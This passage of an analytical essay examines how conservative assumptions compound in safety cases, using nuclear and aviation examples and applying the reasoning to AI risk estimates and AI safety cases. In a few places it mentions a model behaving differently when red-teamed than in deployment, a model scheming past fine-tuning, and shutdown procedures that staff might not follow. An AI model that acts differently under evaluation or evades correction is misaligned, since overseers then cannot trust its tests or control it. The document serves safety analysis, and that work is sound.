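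If the 95th percentiles are 10 times the median, the rule gives about 1,890 against a true value of 172. That is much better than the 100,000 from stacking all five, but still 11 times too high. Much of the excess comes from the means, because the mean of such an uncertain input is 2.7 times its median. Multiplying the five means, with no deliberately conservative values, would give a result at the 94th percentile.

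The rule can also err on the unsafe side, because two cautious values can be too few to cover many small uncertainties. With ten inputs whose 95th percentiles are each 1.5 times the median, the rule gives 2.9 times the median of the product, but the true 95th percentile is 3.6 times the median.

Correlation causes a larger error. In the first example, where the rule gave 18, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms raises the true 95th percentile from 12 to about 70, which puts 18 at only the 87th percentile. Even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to eliminate the rule's margin above the true 95th percentile.

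The result also depends on which two inputs the analyst chooses, which the guide doesn't specify. If two of five independent inputs have a 95th percentile 10 times their median, and the other three have one 1.5 times their median, the true 95th percentile of the product is 28 times its median. Being conservative about the two very uncertain inputs gives 110 times the median, while being conservative about two of the others gives 16 times.

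The rule is therefore reasonable for about five independent, similarly uncertain inputs whose 95th percentiles are roughly 1.5 to 3 times their medians. An analyst who knows that much about the inputs could calculate the percentile directly, so the rule is most useful to people who know these properties only roughly. They should first check that the inputs are independent.

### Excess conservatism in nuclear safety cases

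One nuclear operator described in the guide routinely calculated two doses for each accident, a worst case and a best estimate. For doses from material inside the body, the worst case was about 200 times higher. When the operator reviewed the best estimate, it found that this also contained many conservative assumptions, and the reviewers considered it appropriately conservative already. The worst case was therefore more than 200 times any unbiased estimate.

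A factor of 200 doesn't require any extreme assumptions. The guide lists twelve elements in calculating the dose from an off-site release, from the weather to how much local food people eat. If all twelve multiplied, a 55% allowance on each would produce a factor of nearly 200, though each allowance would look modest to the specialist who made it. But if the elements were independent and each allowance reached its element's 95th percentile, the true 95th percentile of the dose would be less than five times the median.

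Analysts can also stack conservative assumptions without knowing it, because some are built into standard formulas. A common equation for a worker's yearly risk of death multiplies the dose to the most exposed worker by 0.05 deaths per sievert and by the frequency of the accident. This assumes that every worker is present at every accident and receives the highest dose. A site typically needs five shift workers to keep one on duty at all times, so the first assumption alone overstates their risk fivefold. The guide suggests that an overall tenfold reduction in the estimate may sometimes be justified.

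The guide does not break down the overestimate behind the interlock that real fuel never tripped, so that case shows a problem with over-conservatism but not that multiplication caused it. Another of the guide's examples involves several assumptions. Specialists could not prove that packages of self-heating radioactive material would stay intact if a store's ventilation failed. They had ignored heat loss through conduction, assumed that nobody would restore the cooling, and had not examined in detail how hot the packages had to get before releasing anything. On this basis, the safety assessors concluded that the store needed an extra fan with its own electricity supply and a backup generator. A more detailed analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

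Unnecessary precautions can themselves be dangerous. Extra inspection and testing expose maintenance workers to radiation, and a complicated safety case may delay the removal of a hazard. Stacking also distorts comparisons between hazards. Suppose two accidents have the same median dose, but one depends on two of the tenfold inputs above and the other on five. Their true 95th percentiles differ by a factor of less than seven, but their stacked values differ 1,000-fold. A manager who relied on the stacked values might spend nearly the whole budget on preventing the second accident.

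Similar complaints arose over Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, a 1993 article, objected that the EPA had set its limits at a level of risk it considered acceptable and then issued assessment guidelines that led to far greater protection. If an assessment overstates the risk by a factor of 18.5, as in the example with three inputs, a site has to be 18.5 times safer than the stated limit requires. Regulators who want that much protection should choose it openly when they set the limit.

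### AI risk estimates that multiply

Some estimates of AI risk have the same form as a dose calculation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of cyberattack as

\[
E[H] = N \times P \times h,
\]

where \(N\) is the number of attempts, \(P\) is the chance that an attempt succeeds and \(h\) is the harm from a success. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through several phases in turn. Subtracting the harm expected without AI and adding up the types of attack gives the additional harm from a model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four factors, because they separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes.

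If the four factors were independent and each had a 95th percentile 10 times its median, multiplying the four 95th percentiles would give a harm 10,000 times the median, while the true 95th percentile would be 100 times the median. The success rate limits this somewhat, because it is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 runs. An analyst who starts from that 20% can raise it at most fivefold. The number of attackers and the damage they do have no such limit. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor, the experts' estimates varied much more for the quantities than for the probabilities.

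Murray and colleagues avoid stacking conservative values. Each expert gives a central estimate and a confidence interval for every factor, and the researchers fit a distribution to each answer. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values together. The products form a distribution of total damage, and an analyst can read off its 95th percentile or mean. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the same procedure for AI risks in general. The researchers simulate each expert's views separately before pooling them, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor still contributes a pessimistic total. The researchers do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions.

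The nuclear lesson about excess conservatism may not apply to these estimates, because the factors are less likely to be independent. In a radiation accident, the weather doesn't depend on how much material was in the store. But Murray and colleagues infer AI's effect on the factors from a model's scores on the same two cyber benchmarks. If those scores understate how much the model helps attackers, more people may attempt attacks, more attempts may succeed, and each success may do more damage. Four factors at their 95th percentiles would give a result at about the 99.95th percentile under the formula for independent inputs, but the result might be barely above the 95th if the factors have a strong shared cause.

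Correlation can also make an ordinary estimate too low. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all targets are weak. Each stage succeeds 90% of the time against a weak target and 10% of the time against a strong one, so the average is 50%. Multiplying the five averages gives a success rate of about 3%, but the real rate is about 30%, because the same targets are weak at every stage. Multiplying would give the correct rate if each probability were conditional on success in the earlier stages, which is how Anterola and colleagues define it, but someone who estimates each stage separately will probably leave out that condition.

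They also hold the harm from a successful attack fixed, which is optimistic if AI makes successful attacks more damaging. All the values specific to their model are illustrative, so its dollar figures are weak evidence about the actual risk from any AI system. They propose stronger safeguards once an AI model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, a trigger that does not rely on those figures.

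### Arguments of a different form

In the inability argument for cyber, conservative allowances add rather than multiply, because the developer adds them to a score and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose the developer allows 10 points for weak elicitation, 10 for later improvement and 10 for an uncertain pass mark, and each allowance covers 95% of the possible errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the combined allowance of 30 points lies at the 99.8th percentile, the same as for the product of three inputs. But 17 points would have been enough to reach the 95th percentile, so the developer has overestimated by a factor of 1.7, compared with 18.5 for the product. If the errors share a cause, such as a new prompting method that improves every score, the developer may need all 30 points.

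Other assumptions are not quantities, so they cannot be multiplied or added. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer might show that safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant below a threshold. Part of the argument is numerical. Red-teamers measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the developer combines this with estimates of how much time novices would spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. Cautious values for these quantities can compound as they do in a dose calculation.

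The rest of the case depends on claims such as that the red team is more competent on average than a novice attacker, that its test requests are representative, and that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues group these under a single claim, that the evaluation understates how effective the safeguards are. Every assumption in this part of the argument has to hold, so each added assumption gives the case another way to fail. For example, a cautious estimate of how long novices will persist does not make up for a model that behaved differently when the red team tested it.

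## How doubt about the assumptions limits the claim

When an analyst multiplies several cautious inputs, an error in one of them may not matter. Suppose the analyst sets three inputs at ten times their medians, so that the calculated dose is 1,000 times the median. If one true value is 50 times its median and the other two are close to theirs, the true dose is about 50 times the median, and the estimate is still about 20 times too high. For this reason, the Safety Directors Forum considers an optimistic value for one input hard to defend but acceptable, as long as the overall calculation stays conservative.

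Caution in one part of a safety case cannot make up for a false assumption in another. If the proxy tasks in an inability argument measure the wrong skill, better elicitation only gives a more accurate score on an irrelevant test. The assumption that a test environment is cut off from the internet is also either true or false, and it proved false at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Numerical allowances, however, can offset one another, as when a low pass mark makes up for slightly weak elicitation.

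If five assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is \(0.95^5\), or about 77%. Without independence, the chance lies somewhere in the range

\[
1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 75\% \;\le\; P(\text{all five hold}) \;\le\; 95\%.
\]

The probability that all the assumptions hold is at the lower end of its range if no two ever fail together, and at the upper end if they always do. A shared cause of failure therefore makes it more likely that they all hold, whereas correlation between inputs that are multiplied together makes a stacked value less cautious. But when one assumption does fail, others may fail with it, and harm may then be more likely.

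| Assumptions | All hold, if each is 95% likely and independent | Guaranteed minimum, whatever the dependence | Confidence needed in each to guarantee 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.75% |

### The worst case that doubt allows

Software engineers have worked out how this kind of doubt affects a claim about risk. In the early 1990s, British regulators were considering a licence for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor whose primary protection system ran on software. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the plant called on it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nuclear experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this figure. A review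 of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was conservative enough to treat as true.

Bishop and colleagues examine whether such reasoning can ever be justified. They distinguish uncertainty about when a system will fail from uncertainty about the assessment itself. For example, if software survives 4,602 test demands without failing, a standard calculation gives 99% confidence that its failure probability is below one in 1,000. That figure holds only if the tests are representative of real use and the testers notice every failure. An assessor who doubts either condition should be less than 99% confident, and how much less is usually a matter of judgement.

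Suppose an expert is willing to say only that the failure probability is at most \(y\), with confidence \(1-x\). The most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement puts the failure probability at exactly \(y\) if the expert is right and at 1 if the expert is wrong. Averaging over the two cases gives

\[
P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; (1-x)\,y + x \times 1 \;=\; x + y - xy.
\]

The expert can use this figure in a wider safety case as a conservative one, but it can never be smaller than the doubt \(x\). To get from a belief about one in 10,000 to a firm claim of one in 1,000, the Sizewell experts would have needed to be 99.91% confident, which is much stronger than being "reasonably" confident.

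In a safety case for an AI system, \(y\) can stand for the chance of harm if the argument holds, and \(x\) for the chance that it doesn't. With a doubt of 5% and a claimed risk of one in 10,000,

\[
0.05 + 0.0001 - 0.000005 = 0.050095,
\]

or about 5%. Nearly all of this is doubt. If the developer improves the claimed risk tenfold, to one in 100,000, the total barely changes, but halving the doubt halves the total.

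The developer may therefore do better with a weaker claim. Suppose the same expert is 95% confident that the risk is below one in 10,000 and 99.5% confident that it is below one in 1,000. The worst-case risk is 5% under the first claim and 0.6% under the second. The Sizewell experts were right to move to a more modest figure, as long as they asked how confident they were in it.

Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the worst case for a single demand to calculate the chance of surviving many. If the 5% figure is for one year, treating it as a fresh risk each year would give a 40% chance of harm over ten years. But the doubt is about whether the argument is sound, which doesn't change from year to year. If it is sound, the risk over ten years is about 0.1%, and if it isn't, the worst case already assumes harm in the first year, so the ten-year total is about 5.1%.

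### When the argument fails but no harm follows

Harm is not certain just because a safety argument is wrong. A model may be capable of an attack that nobody attempts, or other defences may stop it. If \(q\) is the chance of harm when the argument fails, the total becomes

\[
(1-x)\,y + x\,q.
\]

With \(q\) at 1% and the other figures as before, this is 0.000095 + 0.0005, or about 6 in 10,000. That would meet the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example, but it would be about 6,000 times the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Even with \(q\) at 1%, a developer could meet that lower limit only if their doubt about the whole argument were below one in 100,000.

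Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use the same equation in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which concerns arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the argument that a particle collider won't destroy the Earth. They write it as

\[
P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A),
\]

where \(X\) is the catastrophe and \(A\) is the event that the argument is sound. A scientific paper usually reports only \(P(X \mid A)\). When that number is tiny, the second half of the equation can easily be much larger, so the reported figure says little about the actual probability. Ord and colleagues leave \(P(X \mid \neg A)\) as something to estimate, whereas Bishop and colleagues' bound sets it to 1. Estimating it is more realistic, but someone then has to justify the estimate.

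To justify a \(q\) of 1%, a developer needs evidence that would still hold if the main argument were wrong. It could come from safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous, data on how often people with a dangerous tool use it to cause serious harm, and a record of safe operation. The capability tests used in the main argument can't provide this evidence, since they may be what failed.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much an operating record can lower the worst-case probability of failure. Once a system has handled one demand successfully, nobody can still believe that it always fails. After \(n\) successes, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough not to have caused a failure yet. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 2,000. The worst case is 1.05% before any testing, 0.3%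 after one success and 0.057% after 50. In the example with 5% doubt, the same method gives 1.3% after one success and about 0.03% after 100.

These are large improvements for little testing, but they depend on conditions that an AI developer would struggle to meet. If the claim is about a year of deployment, each demand is a year long, and the developer may have replaced the model before even one is complete. If the claim is about individual attempts at misuse, the system accumulates successes quickly, but attackers change their methods, so past attempts may not be representative of future ones. Victims of serious attacks may also keep them secret, in which case the developer would count some failures as successes.

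This method can't take the worst case below \(y\), however long the record, because it treats every value below \(y\) as if it were \(y\). Bishop and colleagues get past this limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose the expert who is 99% confident in one in 2,000 also thinks there is a 90% chance that the software has no faults. After 1,000 successes, the worst case is then about 3 in 100,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 without that belief. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes experiments to test a similar theory of certification. In that theory, assurance work makes people more confident that software has no faults, and a worst-case calculation covers the possibility that it does.

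An inability argument is similar in spirit because it claims that the model can't do something, not just that it rarely does. But Bishop and colleagues justify believing in a system's perfection by its simplicity and by formal verification of parts of its correctness. Frontier models are not simple, and nobody has proved that one lacks a dangerous capability.

A second argument for the same conclusion could also reduce the doubt. A 1996 British defence standard recommended supporting a claim with two diverse arguments, though it didn't specify how much confidence this would add. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If both depend on the same assumption, for example because they rely on the same proxy method, the chance could still be 5%.

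### Measuring confidence in an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues try to measure the doubt in a real AI argument, the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They use Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of Bishop's co-authors, developed with John Rushby. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and has good evidence, then looks for objections, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

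Barrett and colleagues expand the template's commitment to monitor for novel attacks into a hypothetical claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. These steps add up to seven days only if each begins as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to state this condition as a separate side-claim, which makes the conclusion follow from the premises and gives reviewers something specific to dispute.

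The assessor then weighs the evidence for each claim. The simplest measure compares the probability of a claim \(C\) before and after seeing the evidence \(E\):

\[
P(C \mid E) - P(C).
\]

A reviewer whose confidence rises from 90% to 91% has learned very little from the evidence, even though 91% may look high in a report. A second piece of evidence adds the most when, given the first, it would be surprising unless the claim were true. The assessor still has to choose the probabilities and, because Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold, decide how much weight is enough.

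The objections are called defeaters. A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence is sound but does not support it. In the seven-day example, the developer's evidence for a prompt shutdown is a successful test of its emergency procedure. One defeater would be evidence that staff would not follow the procedure when taking the model offline would cost the company money. Assurance 2.0 treats the shutdown claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, as unsupported until the defeater is resolved. To resolve it, the developer has to refute it, change the system or the argument, or show that the residual risk is minor enough to accept.

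Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to prove correct, using 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different job descriptions. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning, was 19%. If these figures are right, the chance that none of the defeaters is correct is at most 27%, however they depend on one another. The estimates apply to an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would remove most of the defeaters.

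The estimates are weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that their panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 selected questions, and that repeated runs gave similar answers. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement shows that the method is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate.

Residual risks are even harder to address. Assurance 2.0 asks the developer to assess how likely a residual harm is and how severe it would be, so any doubt about the monitoring for novel attacks requires the developer to assess the risk of attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues see no clear way around this, though they suggest that developers could put more effort into showing that society would withstand such an attack.

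To combine the separate judgements into one figure, Assurance 2.0 offers two calculations. If \(p_i\) is the confidence in each part of the argument,

\[
\text{product: } P(C) = \prod_i p_i, \qquad
\text{sum of doubts: } P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i).
\]

Multiplying the confidence in each part assumes that the parts are independent. Adding the doubts doesn't require this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues state that it does. The chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing, however the parts are related. The two are equal when no two parts can fail together. Adding the doubts is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know how the parts are related, and when confidence in each part is high, the resulting overall confidence is only slightly lower than the product.

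When confidence is low, the two calculations can differ a lot. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities to the seven parts of the seven-day claim, including 60% for the evidence that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the claim, while subtracting the summed doubts from 100% left none. To reach 95% by either method, each part would need a probability of about 99.3%. They think this would be extremely difficult for any of the parts, and the seven-day claim is only a fragment of the full safety case. Even with 95% confidence, the worst-case risk would be at least 5% under Bishop and colleagues' bound.

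In practice the parts probably aren't independent. The same budget and staff might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a shortage could weaken all three. Multiplying their probabilities would then understate the chance that all three work. An analyst can model such links with a Bayesian network, which gives each claim a probability that depends on the others. This requires many more probabilities, and each needs its own justification.

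Under both calculations, total confidence may also fall when an author improves an argument by breaking one vague claim into five precise ones, because the assessor can then register doubt about each of the five. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand, which Barrett and colleagues describe as ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the numbers to compare arguments or find weak points, and attach little significance to their absolute values. Many practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues report that, of 19 practitioners interviewed by another group of researchers, 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view.

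### Spending the same conservatism twice

An unchanged argument can also weaken over time if people keep citing the same conservatism against new problems. The Safety Directors Forum guide discusses a calculated dose of 19 mSv, just under a threshold of 20, and suggests that the real value is likely to be nearer 1.9. If 1.9 is the best estimate, the calculation contains a tenfold conservatism.

Suppose three problems come to light over several years. The first triples the expected release, the second triples the amount that gets through the filters, and the third doubles the amount of material in the store. Each time, an engineer replies that the original calculation was conservative by a factor of ten, which more than covers the increase. Each reply would be correct if its problem were the only one. Together, the problems multiply the best estimate by 18, to 34 mSv, which is well above the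 threshold.

This is easy to miss because different people may deal with the problems, and each compares one problem with the original safety case. The guide recommends reviewing the whole argument and calculating a best estimate alongside the conservative one. If the engineers had updated the best estimate after each discovery, they would have recorded 5.7, then 17, then 34 mSv. They would have seen from the second figure that almost no margin was left.

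An AI developer could make the same mistake with an assumption that has no number attached. For example, it might test a model without its safeguards and call this conservative. It could then cite that choice when reviewers complain that elicitation was weak, again when users find a better way to prompt the model, and again when someone finds a way around a safeguard. But testing without safeguards doesn't make up for weak elicitation. It would provide a margin against the other two problems only if the developer knew how much risk the safeguards removed, and that amount falls when someone finds a way around one of them.

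### Assuming the system is safe anyway

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost over £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports his conclusion that, with proper skill and care, its authors would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

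Charles Haddon-Cave traced the failure of the Nimrod safety case to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that those who wrote it saw their job as finding documents to show that the aircraft was safe, rather than looking for gaps. By Barrett and colleagues' measure, such documents carry almost no weight, because the writers were nearly certain the aircraft was safe before they read them.

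BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the Nimrod safety case, left 40% of the hazards in it marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. The presumption that the aircraft was safe had the opposite effect, because people who already believe a conclusion can treat an open question as a formality.

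Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than people took it to be. Even if the risk had been constant, 30 years without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly accident probability of up to about 10%. The risk may also have changed as the aircraft aged. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "ignoring of age issues" and "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military's safety cases. Bishop and colleagues require past demands to be representative of future ones, and a record from a younger fleet does not meet that condition.

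AI developers could make a similar presumption because earlier models caused no catastrophe. Those models were less capable, so their record is a poor guide to the next one. The presumption can also affect the evidence. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of common faults includes an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI systems lacked the ability being tested. If a developer then cites the result to show that a model lacks that ability, the argument is circular, even if every step that builds on the evaluation is valid.

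Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can correct this by trying to be impartial. They compare the people who write a safety case to defence lawyers, who are expected to argue for one side, and recommend assigning others to argue against them, including staff who did not work on the case and reviewers from outside the company. They cite a missile defence system whose safety case was examined by outsiders, who discovered that the system could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of any strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

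## Estimating the distance to a known limit

Nuclear engineers have an alternative to stacking, called best estimate plus uncertainty. They model an accident as realistically as they can, carry the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation, and measure the margin between a high percentile of the result and a fixed limit. The method needs a known limit. For accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, the limit is 1,200°C for the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

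### Why US regulators accepted realistic models

American plant owners originally had to calculate the cladding temperature with models that met a list of conservative requirements. The result was an upper bound, but it didn't show how hot the fuel was likely to get or how much conservatism the model contained. In an early comparison for one American reactor design, the peak temperature from a realistic model was 544°C below the licensing model's figure for the same accident and peak power density.

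In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to allow realistic models as an alternative to conservative ones, so that owners could estimate their margins better. Glaeser (2010) explains in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* that an owner who uses a realistic model must assess its uncertainties and show that the plant would stay within the limits with high probability, which NRC guidance puts at 95% or more. Another reason for the change, he writes, is that conservative models can show events in a misleading order and do not always give conservative results.

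The new analyses showed large margins below 1,200°C, and many utilities then applied to run their reactors at higher power, which would use some of the margin that the old assumptions had hidden. Higher power brings a plant closer to its limits, and Glaeser reports that regulators now examine more closely how owners do the calculations.

Analysts usually remain conservative about some things even when they use a realistic model. Modro (2015) lists the options for the International Atomic Energy Agency, including these three:

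| Approach | Computer model | Which safety systems work | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Conservative assumptions | Conservative values |
| Combined | Best estimate | Conservative assumptions | Conservative values |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Conservative assumptions | Realistic values with their uncertainty |

### Why 59 runs are enough

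*A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) states that the analyst must show that the cladding stays below 1,200°C with a probability of at least 95%. The usual standard also requires 95% confidence in that statement, so engineers call it 95/95. The probability describes how much the temperature could vary because of uncertainty about the inputs. The confidence level accounts for sampling error, since the computer model is slow and the analyst can run it only a limited number of times.

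Analysts often choose the number of runs with a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Each run uses input values drawn at random from their distributions, so it has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the true 95th percentile. The chance that \(n\) independent runs all do so is \(0.95^n\). The largest result therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with probability

\[
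1 - 0.95^n,
\]

which is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.15% for 59. An analyst who makes 59 runs and finds that the hottest is below the limit has met the 95/95 standard.

The formula works for any continuous distribution of results and any number of uncertain inputs, so an analyst with 46 inputs still needs only 59 runs. Random draws avoid stacking because bad values coincide only as often as the inputs' distributions imply, as long as the draws include any correlation between inputs.

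Reactors must meet several limits at once, and Glaeser describes a long dispute about how many extra runs this requires. His organisation, the German research body GRS, proposed counting a run as a success only if it meets every limit. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst can be 95% confident that the chance of meeting all the limits is at least 95%, so no extra runs are needed.

### How much the bound varies

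A bound that depends on the largest of 59 results can change a lot from one analysis to the next. In 90% of repetitions, it will lie between the 95th percentile and the 99.9th. In the earlier example of a dose with three independent tenfold inputs, the true 95th percentile is 54 times the median, but the bound from 59 runs could easily be anything from 55 to about 2,000 times the median. About one analysis in eight would give a bound above 1,000 times the median, which is the figure from stacking the three inputs.

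Analysts can reduce this variation by making more runs and using a lower-ranked result as the bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested this at Idaho National Laboratory for a normally distributed quantity. The overshoot in the table is how much farther above the mean the average bound is than the true 95th percentile.

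| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 41% |
| 93 | Second largest | 29% |
| 124 | Third largest | 24% |
| 153 | Fourth largest | 21% |
| 181 | Fifth largest | 19% |

All five meet the 95/95 standard. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's code, because further runs bring diminishing returns. In the dose example, 153 runs would narrow the range from 55–2,000 times the median to about 54–310 times.

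A regulator may not mind the overshoot. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that less efficient statistical methods can appeal to regulators because they add margin. But an applicant could exploit the randomness by trying several sets of runs and reporting the best. If the true 95th percentile is exactly at the limit, one set of 59 runs has about a 5% chance of passing, while the best of three sets has a 14% chance. Analysts should therefore decide how many runs to do, and which result to use, before they see any results.

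The distributions chosen for the inputs are a bigger source of error. Glaeser says that the ranges analysts give them affect the answer much more than the number of runs does. When teams from several countries analysed the same accident at the Zion nuclear plant in the United States, their results differed even before they added any uncertainty. The model may also be wrong. Mendizábal Sanz expresses this, in slightly simplified form, as

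\[
Y_{\text{true}} = M(X) + D(X),
\]

where \(X\) is the set of inputs, \(M\) is the model and \(D\) is its error. The 59 runs explore \(M\), but analysts can learn about \(D\) only by comparing the model with experiments. If they leave it out, they can be 95% confident about what the model would calculate and still be wrong about the reactor. Doubt about whether the argument is sound therefore limits this method as much as it limits a bounding analysis.

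### Conservative and realistic results for the same accident

Glaeser describes an analysis of a complete break in a main cooling pipe of a 1,300-megawatt German reactor. GRS ran its model 100 times with random inputs and calculated a 95/95 bound on the cladding temperature at each moment of the accident. It also did one "conservative" run of the combined type, with pessimistic values for five inputs, including the reactor's power and how well the fuel conducts heat. The peak temperature in the conservative run was at least as high as the peak of the bound, but at some other times it was cooler than the bound.

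The conservative run was therefore adequate for the peak but optimistic for parts of the rest, which could matter when estimating how long the fuel stays hot. Glaeser explains that pessimistic inputs do not necessarily cover errors in the model itself, for which the run used default settings. The run covered the peak because two of the five inputs affect it very strongly. Several countries accept this kind of analysis for licensing, but the United States does not.

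A value that looks pessimistic can also make the result milder. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, simulated a smaller leak, from a hole three to eight inches across, in a 1,000-megawatt reactor. When only the low-pressure pumps were working, the smallest holes gave the highest temperatures, because the pressure did not fall far enough for the pumps to deliver enough water. An eight-inch hole would therefore have been an optimistic assumption, even though it loses water fastest. For two other inputs, the most harmful value was well inside the range, so an analyst who tried only the extremes would have missed it. These values are approximate because they come from a statistical model fitted to 59 runs.

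Yu and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the remaining conservative assumptions. In 5 of the 59 runs with only low-pressure pumps, the cladding got hotter than their 600°C limit, so this case failed the 95/95 test. They chose that limit to allow for local hot spots, which their code could not detect. With a different set of 72 runs, they estimated an 83% chance of staying below 600°C in this case. But they estimated only a 0.12% chance that the plant would have to rely on the low-pressure pumps. When they included the cases where high-pressure pumps work, the chance of staying below the limit rose to 99.98%.

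The 99.98% depends heavily on the plant's risk model. If whatever broke the pipe could also disable the high-pressure pumps, the 0.12% might be much too low. At 12%, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 2% instead of 0.02%. The calculation covers only sequences that the risk model counts as successes. The model gives a 0.13% chance that the core melts, more than six times the 0.02% that Yu and colleagues calculate.

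### Clean trials of an AI system

An AI developer can use the same statistics to bound how often a model fails. If the chance of failure in each trial is \(p\), the chance of \(n\) independent trials without a failure is \((1-p)^n\). The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

\[
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
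\]

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 59 clean trials, the bound is 5%, as in the nuclear standard. A developer needs 299 clean trials to claim a failure rate below 1%, about 3,000 for one in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a limit of one in ten million per year. To support that limit in this way, a developer would need about 30 million years of deployment without a catastrophe.

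These figures assume independent trials, and tests of AI models are seldom independent. Suppose a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the 30,000 runs are worth only 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of one in 10,000. More often, the runs within a scenario are partly alike. Survey statisticians deal with this by reducing the sample size:

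\[
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},
\]

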